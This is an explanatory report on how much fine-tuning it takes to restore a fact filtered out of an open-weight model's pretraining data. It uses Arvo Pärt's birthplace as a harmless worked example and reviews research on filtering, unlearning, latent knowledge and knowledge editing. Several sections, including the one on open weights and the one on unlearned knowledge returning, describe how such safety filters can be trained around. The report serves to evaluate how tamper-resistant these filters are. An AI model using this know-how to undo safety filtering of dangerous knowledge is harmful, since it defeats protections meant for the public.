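# Restoring a filtered fact to an open-weight language model by small-scale fine-tuning

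## Filtered facts, suppressed facts and what fine-tuning can change

Restoring a filtered fact means training a language model on a fact that its developer kept out of the original training data. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open-weight model further, because its developer has published the weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's output). How much training does it take to restore one fact, and does the model then reason with the fact or only recite it?

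Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest, they run an enormous quantity of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the loss is −log p, and each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If "Warsaw" follows "the capital of Poland is" often enough, the weights change so that the model gives "Warsaw" a high probability there, and in that sense the model has learned the fact without anyone entering it.

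Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure on a much smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose. It can adjust every weight, or keep the original weights fixed and train small added matrices, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA adds a product BA to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, where B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. With r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. One exposure is one training pass over one text that states a fact. Twenty such texts over three epochs (passes through the whole set) make sixty exposures.

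### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering acts on the training data before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list typical of the topic, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A gentler filter, used only for the last phase of pretraining, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it rated harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by marking individual tokens rather than whole documents. The marked tokens either stay visible as context but are excluded from the loss, or are replaced with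 a placeholder.

Both teams removed a whole domain. A domain filter can be crude, since losing some harmless biology does little damage. Filtering out a single fact is harder, because the neighbouring facts have to be kept.

In unlearning, the developer trains a model after pretraining to stop showing knowledge it has already learned, for example by scrambling the internal activity triggered by text on the topic. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and unlearned knowledge does tend to return after brief further training. Their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the whole missing domain for far longer than unlearned models did, though in *DETER* (2026) a filtered model matched an unfiltered one's loss on medical text after only about 100,000 medical tokens.

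### A composer without a birthplace

Take a harmless case. The Estonian composer Arvo Pärt was born in 1935 in Paide, a town of about 8,000 people. Suppose a developer deletes from the pretraining data every statement that he was born there, and touches nothing else. The data still contain "Paide is in Järva County" and "Pärt composed *Spiegel im Spiegel*", so the model can learn both. The middle link has gone:

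*Spiegel im Spiegel* → Pärt → [missing] → Paide → Järva County

Without the fact that Pärt was born in Paide, the model fails on two questions. Both are two-hop questions, whose answers require joining two facts through a shared item, called the bridge. "In which county was Pärt born?" requires knowing his birthplace and then that town's county. The bridge is Paide, and the missing fact is the first hop. "In which town was the composer of *Spiegel im Spiegel* born?" requires knowing the composer and then his birthplace, so the bridge is Pärt and the missing fact is the second hop.

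The birthplace can be in one of four states in a given model. It is *known* if the model gives it reliably. It is *suppressed* if the model learned it and later training stopped the model from producing it, but a trace remains in the weights. It is *partly known* if the filter left leaks or hints that make the model more likely to answer Paide, but not reliably. It is *absent* if the weights hold no usable trace of it. In this report, "restore" is used for absent facts and "recover" for suppressed ones.

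A filtered fact is absent from a model only if the filter removed everything in the training data that gives the answer away. This is hard to do for single facts.

### What gets past the filter

Some leaks occur because the filter misses a passage. An article on Paide might list Pärt among the town's notable people without the words "born in". An Estonian text might use "sündis Paides" ("was born in Paide"), and an old German source might use the town's German name, Weißenstein. Stray passages like these can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents with the occasional French phrase in them, picked up basic French. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes an experiment that removes facts from Persian text to test whether a model learns them from English instead.

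Other leaks remain even after a thorough search. The experiment closest to the Pärt case is in *Under the Influence* (2026), where Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2-type models with and without the training data that supported individual facts. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both of its entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions in the corpus. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer above all the other candidates (about 32 on average) under three different wordings.

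Filtering lowered accuracy only slightly, by 3.7 points from 18.8% on one corpus and by 3.2 points from 20.5% on Wikipedia. These net figures understate the filter's effect, because the filtered models also got some facts right that the unfiltered models had missed. This happened in part because deleting "Warsaw" removed a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. On the first corpus, the unfiltered model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts tested, and the filtered model lost 52 of those. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of about 660. The filter therefore worked on roughly 40 to 46% of the facts it targeted, and the rest stayed answerable even though the sentences that stated them had been deleted. Each comparison rests on a single training run with very small models, and some of these gains and losses must be noise.

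The answers come partly from what the paper calls answer priors, when a model with no information about a person guesses the most common answer for people of that kind. They also come partly from training sentences that name only one of the two entities. Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which training sentences had most influenced the answers. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both.

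*Rewriting History* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Removing the texts that named a fact's subject and object together weakened learning, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Removing every text that mentioned the entities at all did prevent learning.

Deleting every mention of Pärt and Paide might well make the birthplace absent, but it would also delete related facts such as "Pärt composed *Spiegel im Spiegel*" and "Paide is in Järva County", leaving nothing to reason with. A filter that keeps those facts also keeps the single-name sentences that leak the birthplace. The example is therefore best treated as an idealisation, and a real model filtered this way could easily end up with partial knowledge of the birthplace.

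A model might also learn a filtered fact by combining hints that no filter for explicit statements could catch. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labelled place. The model could afterwards identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no training text had contained that information about City 50337. But this took about 5,000 statements about each hidden city in one fine-tuning run, and the paper describes the ability as unreliable, particularly in smaller models. A handful of hints about Pärt's childhood, scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens, would be much weaker evidence.

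### What a wrong answer leaves open

Pärt was born in Paide, but a model might answer "Tallinn" for any of three reasons. If the fact is absent, Tallinn is the obvious guess for an Estonian. If the fact is suppressed, unlearning has made Paide less likely, leaving Tallinn as the next most likely answer. If the fact is partly known, the model may give Paide some extra probability, but not enough to make it the top answer.

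The wrong answer can be the same word even when nobody has filtered or unlearned anything. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. To measure knowledge, they paired each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, scored both, and defined K as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For example, if Paide is correct and the wrong answers are Tallinn, Tartu, Rakvere and Pärnu, a model that scores Paide above every town except Tallinn has K = 3/4. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on the output, the model has latent knowledge, information in its weights that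 its ordinary answers do not show.

On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the model's outputs showed. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The 9% figure is striking, but the team used only one wording per question, and someone had to supply the true answer before the probe could rank it. A high rank shows that the weights favour Paide but not why, so a probe might not distinguish a strong hint from a suppressed fact. A failed probe also proves little, since a better one might have found something.

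Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, rely on the model's behaviour alone. They call a fact encoded if the model produces it at least once in a setting close to the original text, such as a biography that breaks off just before the name of the town. They call it known only if the model gets it right in more than half of its graded answers on each of four questions, two that run from subject to object ("Where was Pärt born?") and two in reverse ("Which composer was born in Paide?"). The best of the 13 models they tested had encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

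Correct answers need the same caution. Calderon and colleagues separately classify facts that a model has not encoded but gets right once it can reason first, by inference from other facts or by educated guessing. For example, a model that had learned "Pärt comes from Järva County" might well answer Paide, the county's capital.

Further training on text that does not contain the fact separates suppressed facts from absent ones fairly cleanly. Such text cannot supply the birthplace, so if the model starts answering "Paide", and does not do so for other Estonians as well, the answer was probably already in the weights.

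### Three standards of success

Suppose someone fine-tunes the filtered model on sentences about Pärt's birth. When has the fact been restored?

The lowest standard is that the model states the fact when asked. After enough exposures to "Arvo Pärt was born in Paide", the model will complete that sentence, and it may well answer correctly when asked where he was born. As a control, the tester has to ask about a few other Estonian composers, because a model that now gives Paide as the birthplace of all of them hasn't learned a fact specific to Pärt.

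A stricter standard requires the model to answer reworded questions, such as "What is Pärt's home town?" or "Which town can claim the composer as a native?" It also includes the harder, reverse question about composers from Paide. Calderon and colleagues found that models do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, even when they can pick the right answer from a list.

The highest standard is that the model draws conclusions from the fact, which the two-hop questions test. The training sentences need not mention Järva County or *Spiegel im Spiegel*, so the model has to connect the new fact with older ones it learned separately. If the tester allows a chain of thought, the model can write "Pärt was born in Paide" and then recall which county Paide is in. Otherwise, it has to make the connection internally.

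The number of examples needed depends on the standard for counting a fact as restored. Ten examples might be enough for a model to recite a fact but not enough for the same model to answer the county question about it. Any figure for the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a fact should therefore be reported with the test used.

### Why the cost matters for open weights

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch what users ask, block some requests and change the model later. Once the weights are public, the company can do none of this, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it. Any judgment of a filter must therefore consider how hard it is to undo. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the biology experiments, claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering. According to this account, someone with enough good data will train the knowledge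 back in, and the hope is that people without such data will not manage it.

That hope seems weak for a single fact. Anyone who knows where Pärt was born can write fifty sentences about it in an afternoon. They may not even need to train the model, because EleutherAI also found that filtered models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included the relevant passage. If someone already has the fact, a filter can at most keep the model from using it unprompted in the middle of a longer piece of reasoning. Fine-tuning on a few dozen sentences would undo that too only if the model then met the highest of the three standards.

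## How training steps write one fact into the weights

Suppose someone fine-tunes the filtered model on the sentence "Arvo Pärt was born in Paide". A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, perhaps "Ar", "vo", "P", "ärt", "was", "born", "in", "Pa" and "ide" (the cuts differ between models). The model predicts each token using only the text to its left, and each token adds a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

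Most words in the sentence contribute little to the loss. After "Arvo Pärt was", the model already gives "born" a probability p near 1, so the loss on that word is near zero. Most of the loss comes from the town's name, which is the missing fact. Some training setups count only that part. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on pairs of a prompt and an answer, and computed the loss only on the answer tokens.

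### The gradient for one token

The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token and converts each score s into a probability p, which is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score as p − 1 for the right token and p for any wrong token. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the right token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

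Suppose the model gives Paide a probability of 0.001, Tallinn 0.6, Tartu 0.1 and everything else a combined 0.299. The push on Paide is +0.999, and the pushes on the others are −0.6, −0.1 and −0.299, which add up to −0.999. Once Paide's probability reaches 0.9, the push on it falls to +0.1.

### Sixteen exposures in a toy model

This calculation uses invented numbers and is not an estimate for any real model. It treats "Paide" as one token against all others, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single score for Paide. The score starts at z = −7, and each exposure adds 0.5(1 − p) to it, where 0.5 is the step size.

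| Exposures | z | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.00 | 0.0009 | 7.00 |
| 4 | −5.00 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| 8 | −3.04 | 0.046 | 3.08 |
| 12 | −1.23 | 0.23 | 1.49 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 36 | 2.24 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The probability of Paide, p, passes one half at the 16th exposure. After eight exposures it is still below 5%, and a few sampled answers will probably show no change, although z is already more than halfway to zero. The loss is therefore a better measure of progress at this stage. Progress is also slow at the end, because each exposure raises z less as p rises. Reaching 0.9 takes 36 exposures, and reaching 0.99 takes about 220.

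If the step size doubles to 1, Paide's probability passes one half at the 8th exposure instead of the 16th. The number of exposures needed is roughly (1 − z₀)/η, where z₀ is the starting score and η is the step size. If the filter leaked enough for Paide to start at z = −3, a probability of about 5%, 8 exposures would also be enough at the original step size of 0.5.

In the toy model, a step size of 10 would raise the probability of Paide to 95% after one exposure, with no side effects, because z affects only this prediction. A step that large is riskier in a real network, where the same weights are used for every other sentence. The gradient also gives the slope only at the current weights, and a long step can land where that slope no longer holds.

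In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, a single-author preprint, Saka (2026) trained models with gradient steps on books as they read them. For one small model, raising the learning rate, which scales each step, from 0.01 to 0.03 made the first tenth of each book harder to predict than with no training. A model of a different type broke down at 0.01, with its loss rising from 9.3 to 41.6.

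Saka also wrote single facts into a 4-billion-parameter model. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 left recall at 3%, while 20 passes raised verbatim recall to 100%. Writing 30 facts in a row, with 20 passes each, lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of this loss came from answers that lacked the required marker, but 14 points remained under lenient grading. At a fifth of the learning rate, the model stored less than half as much, and its score still fell by 36 points.

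### What the toy leaves out

The name "Paide" may be split into two tokens, and the model has to get both right. After "Pa", it could still continue with "Paldiski", another Estonian town. If both tokens start at z = −7 and improve together, the probability of the whole name passes one half at the 20th exposure.

Fewer exposures are needed when the remaining probability is split among several rival answers. A model that always gives its most probable answer will answer Paide once Paide is more probable than Tallinn, even if Paide's probability is still below one half. If Tallinn keeps half of the remaining probability, Paide overtakes it at the 14th exposure.

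The larger omission is that other facts share the weights. Kaplan and colleagues model a network's store of facts as one matrix W, which maps a subject's internal vector k, its key, to scores for the possible answers. One training step on a new fact adds

η(u − ū)kᵀ

to W. Here u is the output direction of the right answer, and ū is the average direction of all the answers, weighted by their current probabilities. For another subject with key k′, the scores change in proportion to the overlap k · k′. The derivation holds the keys fixed and covers only small steps, so it predicts which facts suffer most but not by how much.

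Suppose the key for Veljo Tormis, another Estonian composer, has the same length as Pärt's and a cosine of 0.71 with it, the average Kaplan and colleagues measured between real cities and invented names made from pieces of real ones. Sixteen toy exposures that raise Paide's score by 7.09 for Pärt then raise it by 5.03 for Tormis. If Paide's score for Tormis also started at −7, the model now gives him a 12% chance of coming from Paide, though no training sentence mentioned him.

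The experiments fit this explanation. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model the countries of 10,000 invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", its accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 10.3 points. The drop was 2.1 points when the names were random identifiers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) derives the same dependence on overlapping keys, and adds that the errors of several new facts partly cancel where their answers differ. Fifty sentences that all end in "Paide" share the same answer, so their errors don't cancel in this way, and training on them also pushes the model towards "Paide" in general.

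Training on a single fact can damage what a model knows about similar subjects. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on one false statement at a time. The false answer then outscored the true one every time on the trained statement and 96.6% of the time on rewordings. For similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, that answer outscored the false one only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0% before training. Limiting how far each weight could move raised this figure to 78.6%, but success on rewordings fell to 47.9%. These edits had to displace an answer the model already knew, so adding an absent fact may take smaller weight changes.

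The model can also tie the fact to the training wording instead of to Pärt. When it predicts "Paide", its internal state reflects the name, the words "was born in" and the layout of the text. "What is Pärt's home town?" produces a different state, and the update affects the answer only to the extent that the two states overlap. The same kind of overlap that leads the model to associate Tormis with Paide therefore also lets it answer reworded questions about Pärt. Saka's 20 passes gave 100% recall on the trained wording but 50% on rewordings. In a 27-billion-parameter model, recall on reworded questions was 78% in the plain question-and-answer layout of the training text, and 30% when the same questions used the model's chat format.

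### Where the change lands

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal vector. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 statements. Keeping the noise, they put back one recorded vector at a time. A single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, restored 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that position, peaking at 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues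 concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and output stored information about the subject, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

A method called ROME tests this idea by writing facts directly into one such block. Like the gradient step above, it adds a single column times a single row to the weights. It first adjusts the row, using statistics from Wikipedia text, to disturb the block's other stored facts as little as possible. On GPT-J, ROME reached 99.1% on rewordings and kept 78.9% on neighbours, so the trade-off in plain fine-tuning is avoidable. Each edit works in only one direction, so "Paide is the birthplace of Arvo Pärt" would need a second edit.

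Later tracing results are mostly consistent with this. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds it in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers matters more than the feed-forward blocks.

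A more serious objection is that tracing does not show where to write a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and knowing where tracing had located each fact explained only another 0.1 percentage points. ROME also worked well at every layer tested except the last. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that the best possible edits at random locations can match the effect of training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at that location, and someone restoring a fact does not need to find where it would naturally be stored.

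In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to restoration. They fine-tuned four models on invented film casts, then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights switched in only at chosen tokens. Switching them in at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while switching them in everywhere else recovered almost none. At the last token, most of the recovery came from the feed-forward blocks of the final layers and the matrix that passes on attention's output. The pattern also held, more weakly, for 20 real films released after the model. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its token was among the model's top five predictions, which is an easier test than stating the fact.

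Attention alone can evidently hold a few new facts, so the trainer may not have to change the feed-forward blocks. O'Neill and colleagues wrote 20 facts into a model one after another. In one test, they attached LoRA to only two of the attention matrices, and the model answered 44.4% of questions applying or combining the earlier facts, compared with 45.6% when LoRA was on every attention and feed-forward matrix. Kaplan and colleagues got a very different result when they trained a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. It learned 94.1% of the unknown facts with only the feed-forward blocks trainable and 1.0% with only attention trainable. The two experiments differ in learning rate, number of facts and wording, so it is unclear why their results differ.

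Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA of rank r can change a matrix in at most r independent directions. This limit matters little for one fact because, in this simplified picture, a single step on a single key changes the matrix in only one direction. O'Neill and colleagues used rank 16.

### Counting the cost

Each training step updates the weights once, using one batch of examples. The number of steps is therefore the number of exposures (examples times epochs) divided by the batch size. O'Neill and colleagues used 24 examples per fact and a batch size of 1, so one epoch took 24 steps, and their longest runs took 192 steps, or eight epochs. With a batch size of 8, the same 192 exposures would take 24 steps.

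At 12 tokens each, 192 exposures total 2,304 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each of their models on about 240 million times as many. By a common rule of thumb, training all of a model's weights takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,304 tokens takes about 55 trillion operations. LoRA takes roughly a third fewer operations because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights.

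The number of steps alone gives almost no indication of how much training the fact received. In the toy model, ten steps on one sentence raise the probability of Paide to 11% with a step size of 0.5 and to 73% with a step size of 1. If each batch holds 16 sentences and only one is about Pärt, averaging the gradient over the batch cuts that sentence's contribution to a sixteenth. Ten steps then leave Paide at about 0.1%, and it would take 256 steps to pass 50%. If all 16 sentences are copies of the Pärt sentence, 16 steps are enough, but that is still 256 exposures.

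Learning rates do not transfer between methods either. O'Neill and colleagues needed 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning to get similar accuracy from the first fact. These rates are not comparable with Saka's much higher 0.01 because the optimizers differ. Saka used plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, while O'Neill and colleagues used AdamW, which first divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size.

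## How many exposures a missing fact needs

The most direct way to measure how many exposures a missing fact needs would be to pretrain a model without the fact, confirm that the fact is absent, and then count the exposures it takes to train it in. A search of the preprint literature found no such experiment, and the closest ones cover only part of this procedure. Sindlinger and colleagues withheld the sentences that supported particular facts but did not train those facts back in. According to *Rewriting History*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) deleted every document in which the key terms of a set of questions appeared together, which removed 30% of the pretraining data, and then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. *Rewriting History* also reports experiments that added documents, moving those that named both a fact's subject and its object into an earlier stretch of pretraining.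 The models learned more of those facts early, but the swap replaced between 1.3 and 9.9% of the documents at once, so the results don't show how many exposures any one fact needed.

The number of exposures therefore has to be estimated from experiments with other kinds of facts. Some researchers have inserted invented facts into ordinary training, which guarantees that the model had never seen them. But invented facts usually have invented subjects, whereas a filtered model knows a lot about both Pärt and Paide. Others have fine-tuned models on obscure real facts. The model may know the subjects of these facts, but researchers can only infer from its wrong answers that it doesn't know the facts themselves. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, chose real facts because they worried that a model might treat fake ones differently.

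### Eight hundred medical codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) provide the most useful count in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms, gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 of these terms and their codes, using LoRA with rank 64. Each pair appeared in five wordings, so an epoch had 4,000 examples, or 125 steps at a batch size of 32. For each pair, they recorded the first epoch after which the model's most probable answer was the right code.

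Before training, the model gave the right code for 22 of the 800 terms, or 2.8%. After 20 epochs, which amounted to 100 exposures to each pair, it had learned 71.9%.

The model learned codes faster when it already had latent knowledge of them. Before any training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge if at least one was right. At five exposures per epoch, pairs with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs, or about 15 exposures, while the others took 11.4 epochs, or about 57 exposures. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the pairs with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest. Among pairs with latent knowledge, codes that came up in at least a tenth of the samples took about 5 exposures, and codes that came up less often took about 17.

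The average of 57 exposures needs careful interpretation because the model never learned 30% of the codes in that group. It learned these codes fastest around the fourth epoch, so an average of 11.4 epochs is hard to explain unless the unlearned codes were counted as taking all 20. If they were, the codes it did learn took about 7.7 epochs on average, or 38 exposures, and the others would have needed more than 100 exposures. The published averages also imply that the group with latent knowledge was small, with only about 60 of the 800 pairs.

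These counts are probably higher than a fact like Pärt's birthplace needs. The codes are arbitrary, so nothing about ataxia suggests 0001251, and the model has to get every digit right, whereas Paide is a town name it has already learned. The learning rate started at 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate O'Neill and colleagues used for LoRA, and fell during training, so later exposures changed the weights less. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried no other settings, and they cite earlier work suggesting that up to 100 epochs can teach a model nearly all such codes. The model was also learning 800 facts at once. After 57 exposures to one pair, it had taken about 1,400 training steps, nearly all of them on other pairs.

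Other features of the experiment also make its counts too low for a truly absent fact. Nobody had filtered these codes out of the pretraining data, and the experiment excluded the roughly 40% of terms that never appear in the ontology's annotations of the medical literature. Fifty wrong samples also don't prove that a code is absent, because a model that gives the right code 1% of the time will miss all 50 times in 61% of cases. The slower group must therefore include some partly known codes.

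The study also counts a code as learned the first time the model gives it correctly, even if the model loses it later. In a parallel experiment with codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, the model gave 43 codes correctly before training but got 24 of them wrong at least once during training. It was far less likely to make these errors on codes in the training set.

### What one exposure adds

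Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi checked only whether the top answer was right, so their results don't show what happens between the first exposure and the first correct answer. An older experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) does show this. Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate weights. They mixed in invented passages, including one about the "fortieth government of Mars". The model saw a passage either once or ten times, 100 steps apart, with the ten versions either identical or reworded. At every step, they measured the log-probability the model gave to the passage's key phrases.

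The log-probability jumped soon after each exposure and then fell while the model trained on other text. Repeated exposures added up because each new jump started from a slightly higher level than the last. The share of the gain that disappeared grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between the 10th and the 100th step after an exposure as between the 100th and the 1,000th. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than rewordings, but their gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the remaining gains were about the same.

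This fading matters less for someone restoring a single fact. It happens because the model goes on training on other things, and someone restoring only Pärt's birthplace can run all the exposures back to back and then stop. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar arrangement, in which the model learns one fact at a time from batches of paraphrases of a single statement. The fading would matter if someone mixed the fact into a larger fine-tuning set or fine-tuned the model again afterwards. Chang and colleagues found that when they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure added more but the gain disappeared sooner, and fine-tuning batches are usually even smaller.

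Chang and colleagues also found that each exposure raised the log-probability more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one, with the learning rate matched. The gain per exposure was about the same whether the model had been pretrained on 170 billion tokens or 1.5 trillion. On this evidence, a larger filtered model should need fewer exposures, but the comparison is from 2024 and covers only two sizes. Nobody appears to have repeated it on the much larger open-weight models of 2026.

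None of these measurements shows how many exposures a model needs before it states the fact. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that a fact starts to appear in a model's answers once enough small gains have built up.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested the effect of a single exposure by training 32 small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) from scratch. Runs with the same random seed differed only in one row of one early batch, which in some runs contained a 194-token passage about either a real but obscure person or an invented one. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than those that had not, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. A gain of 0.04 nats raises a token's probability by about 4%, such as from 0.001 to 0.00104. These gains are averaged over the whole passage, including easy words,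 so the gain on the key words may have been larger.

By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the gain. This is reasonable evidence that the gain faded for the invented person, because the test could have detected a remaining effect of 0.025. It is very weak evidence for the real person, because the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 0.079, nearly twice the original gain.

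Side effects can show up after very few exposures. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, many of them absurd. They trained another model on each text separately, placing it in one of the eight slots in a batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on a text that ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion, the model also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water and for human skin. There was very little of this spill-over when the model had originally given the keyword a probability above about 0.001 in its context, and more when the keyword had been less likely. The pattern was visible after three exposures spaced 20 batches apart.

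In the toy model of the previous section, Paide started at a probability of 0.001, right at this threshold. A few exposures might therefore make Paide more likely as the birthplace of other Estonians before the model reliably gives it for Pärt. Sun and colleagues measured changes in probability, not correct answers, so their experiment can't show which happens first. They reduced the spill-over either by rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually or by discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates. In PaLM 2, a Google model, these methods cut the median spill-over by 75% and 96% respectively, and the model still learned the text.

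### Why unknown facts are slow to learn

Gekhman and colleagues provide a second rough count. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on questions with short answers, such as "Where is Paris located?" To decide which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers to each question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts in their dataset.

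The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs, it answered every training question correctly. Each fact had one question, so the model saw each fact once per epoch. Therefore, 5 to 10 exposures were too few for most unknown facts, but 50 were enough for all of them. Answering the training questions was an easy test because the model had already seen those same questions.

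The model also got worse at other questions as it fitted the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version only on unknown facts and tested it on other facts that the original model reliably knew. It got 95.6% of these right at the early peak but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. A version trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98%. Kaplan and colleagues later rebuilt this experiment and described the damage as forgetting. The harm grew in proportion to the share of unknown facts the model had fitted, so one missing fact in a large and otherwise familiar training set should do little harm. The experiment did not test training on one missing fact alone.

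Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation for the slow start. They trained small models (about 44 million parameters) on artificial biographies that gave each invented person a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other details. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, it learned almost nothing about them in the first few hundred steps, while its knowledge of the people it had already learned about collapsed. The effect was stronger with more new people, so it is presumably mild for a single fact.

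Part of the trouble was that the model gave confident wrong answers about new people, and training had to undo this confidence first. The same could happen with Pärt, because a filtered model that gives a high probability to Tallinn as his birthplace needs more training than one that gives every Estonian town the same probability.

### Why a filtered model is not blank

Zucchet and colleagues' experiments also show why adding a fact to a trained model differs from teaching a new model its first facts. During pretraining, a model first learned which answers were common overall. It then stopped improving for a long time before it started to learn facts about individual people. During this plateau, its attention blocks were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.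 Fine-tuning on new people barely changed these patterns.

A filtered model has this general machinery because it learned to recall millions of other facts. This may also explain why Chang and colleagues found no benefit from further pretraining. Even their earliest models were trained on 170 billion tokens, so they were probably past any such plateau.

Besides this machinery, a model with Pärt's birthplace filtered out may have three other advantages. It knows who Pärt is and that the answer should be a town, probably an Estonian one, and it may have picked up hints that the filter missed. The toy model from the previous section, with the step size still at 0.5, shows roughly how much the last two could matter. The starting probabilities are again invented.

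| What the model has to go on | Starting probability of Paide | Exposures to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with 50,000 tokens equally likely | 0.00002 | 24 |
| It expects an Estonian town but strongly favours Tallinn | 0.001 | 16 |
| It considers about 50 Estonian towns equally likely | 0.02 | 10 |
| Hints point towards Paide | 0.05 | 8 |

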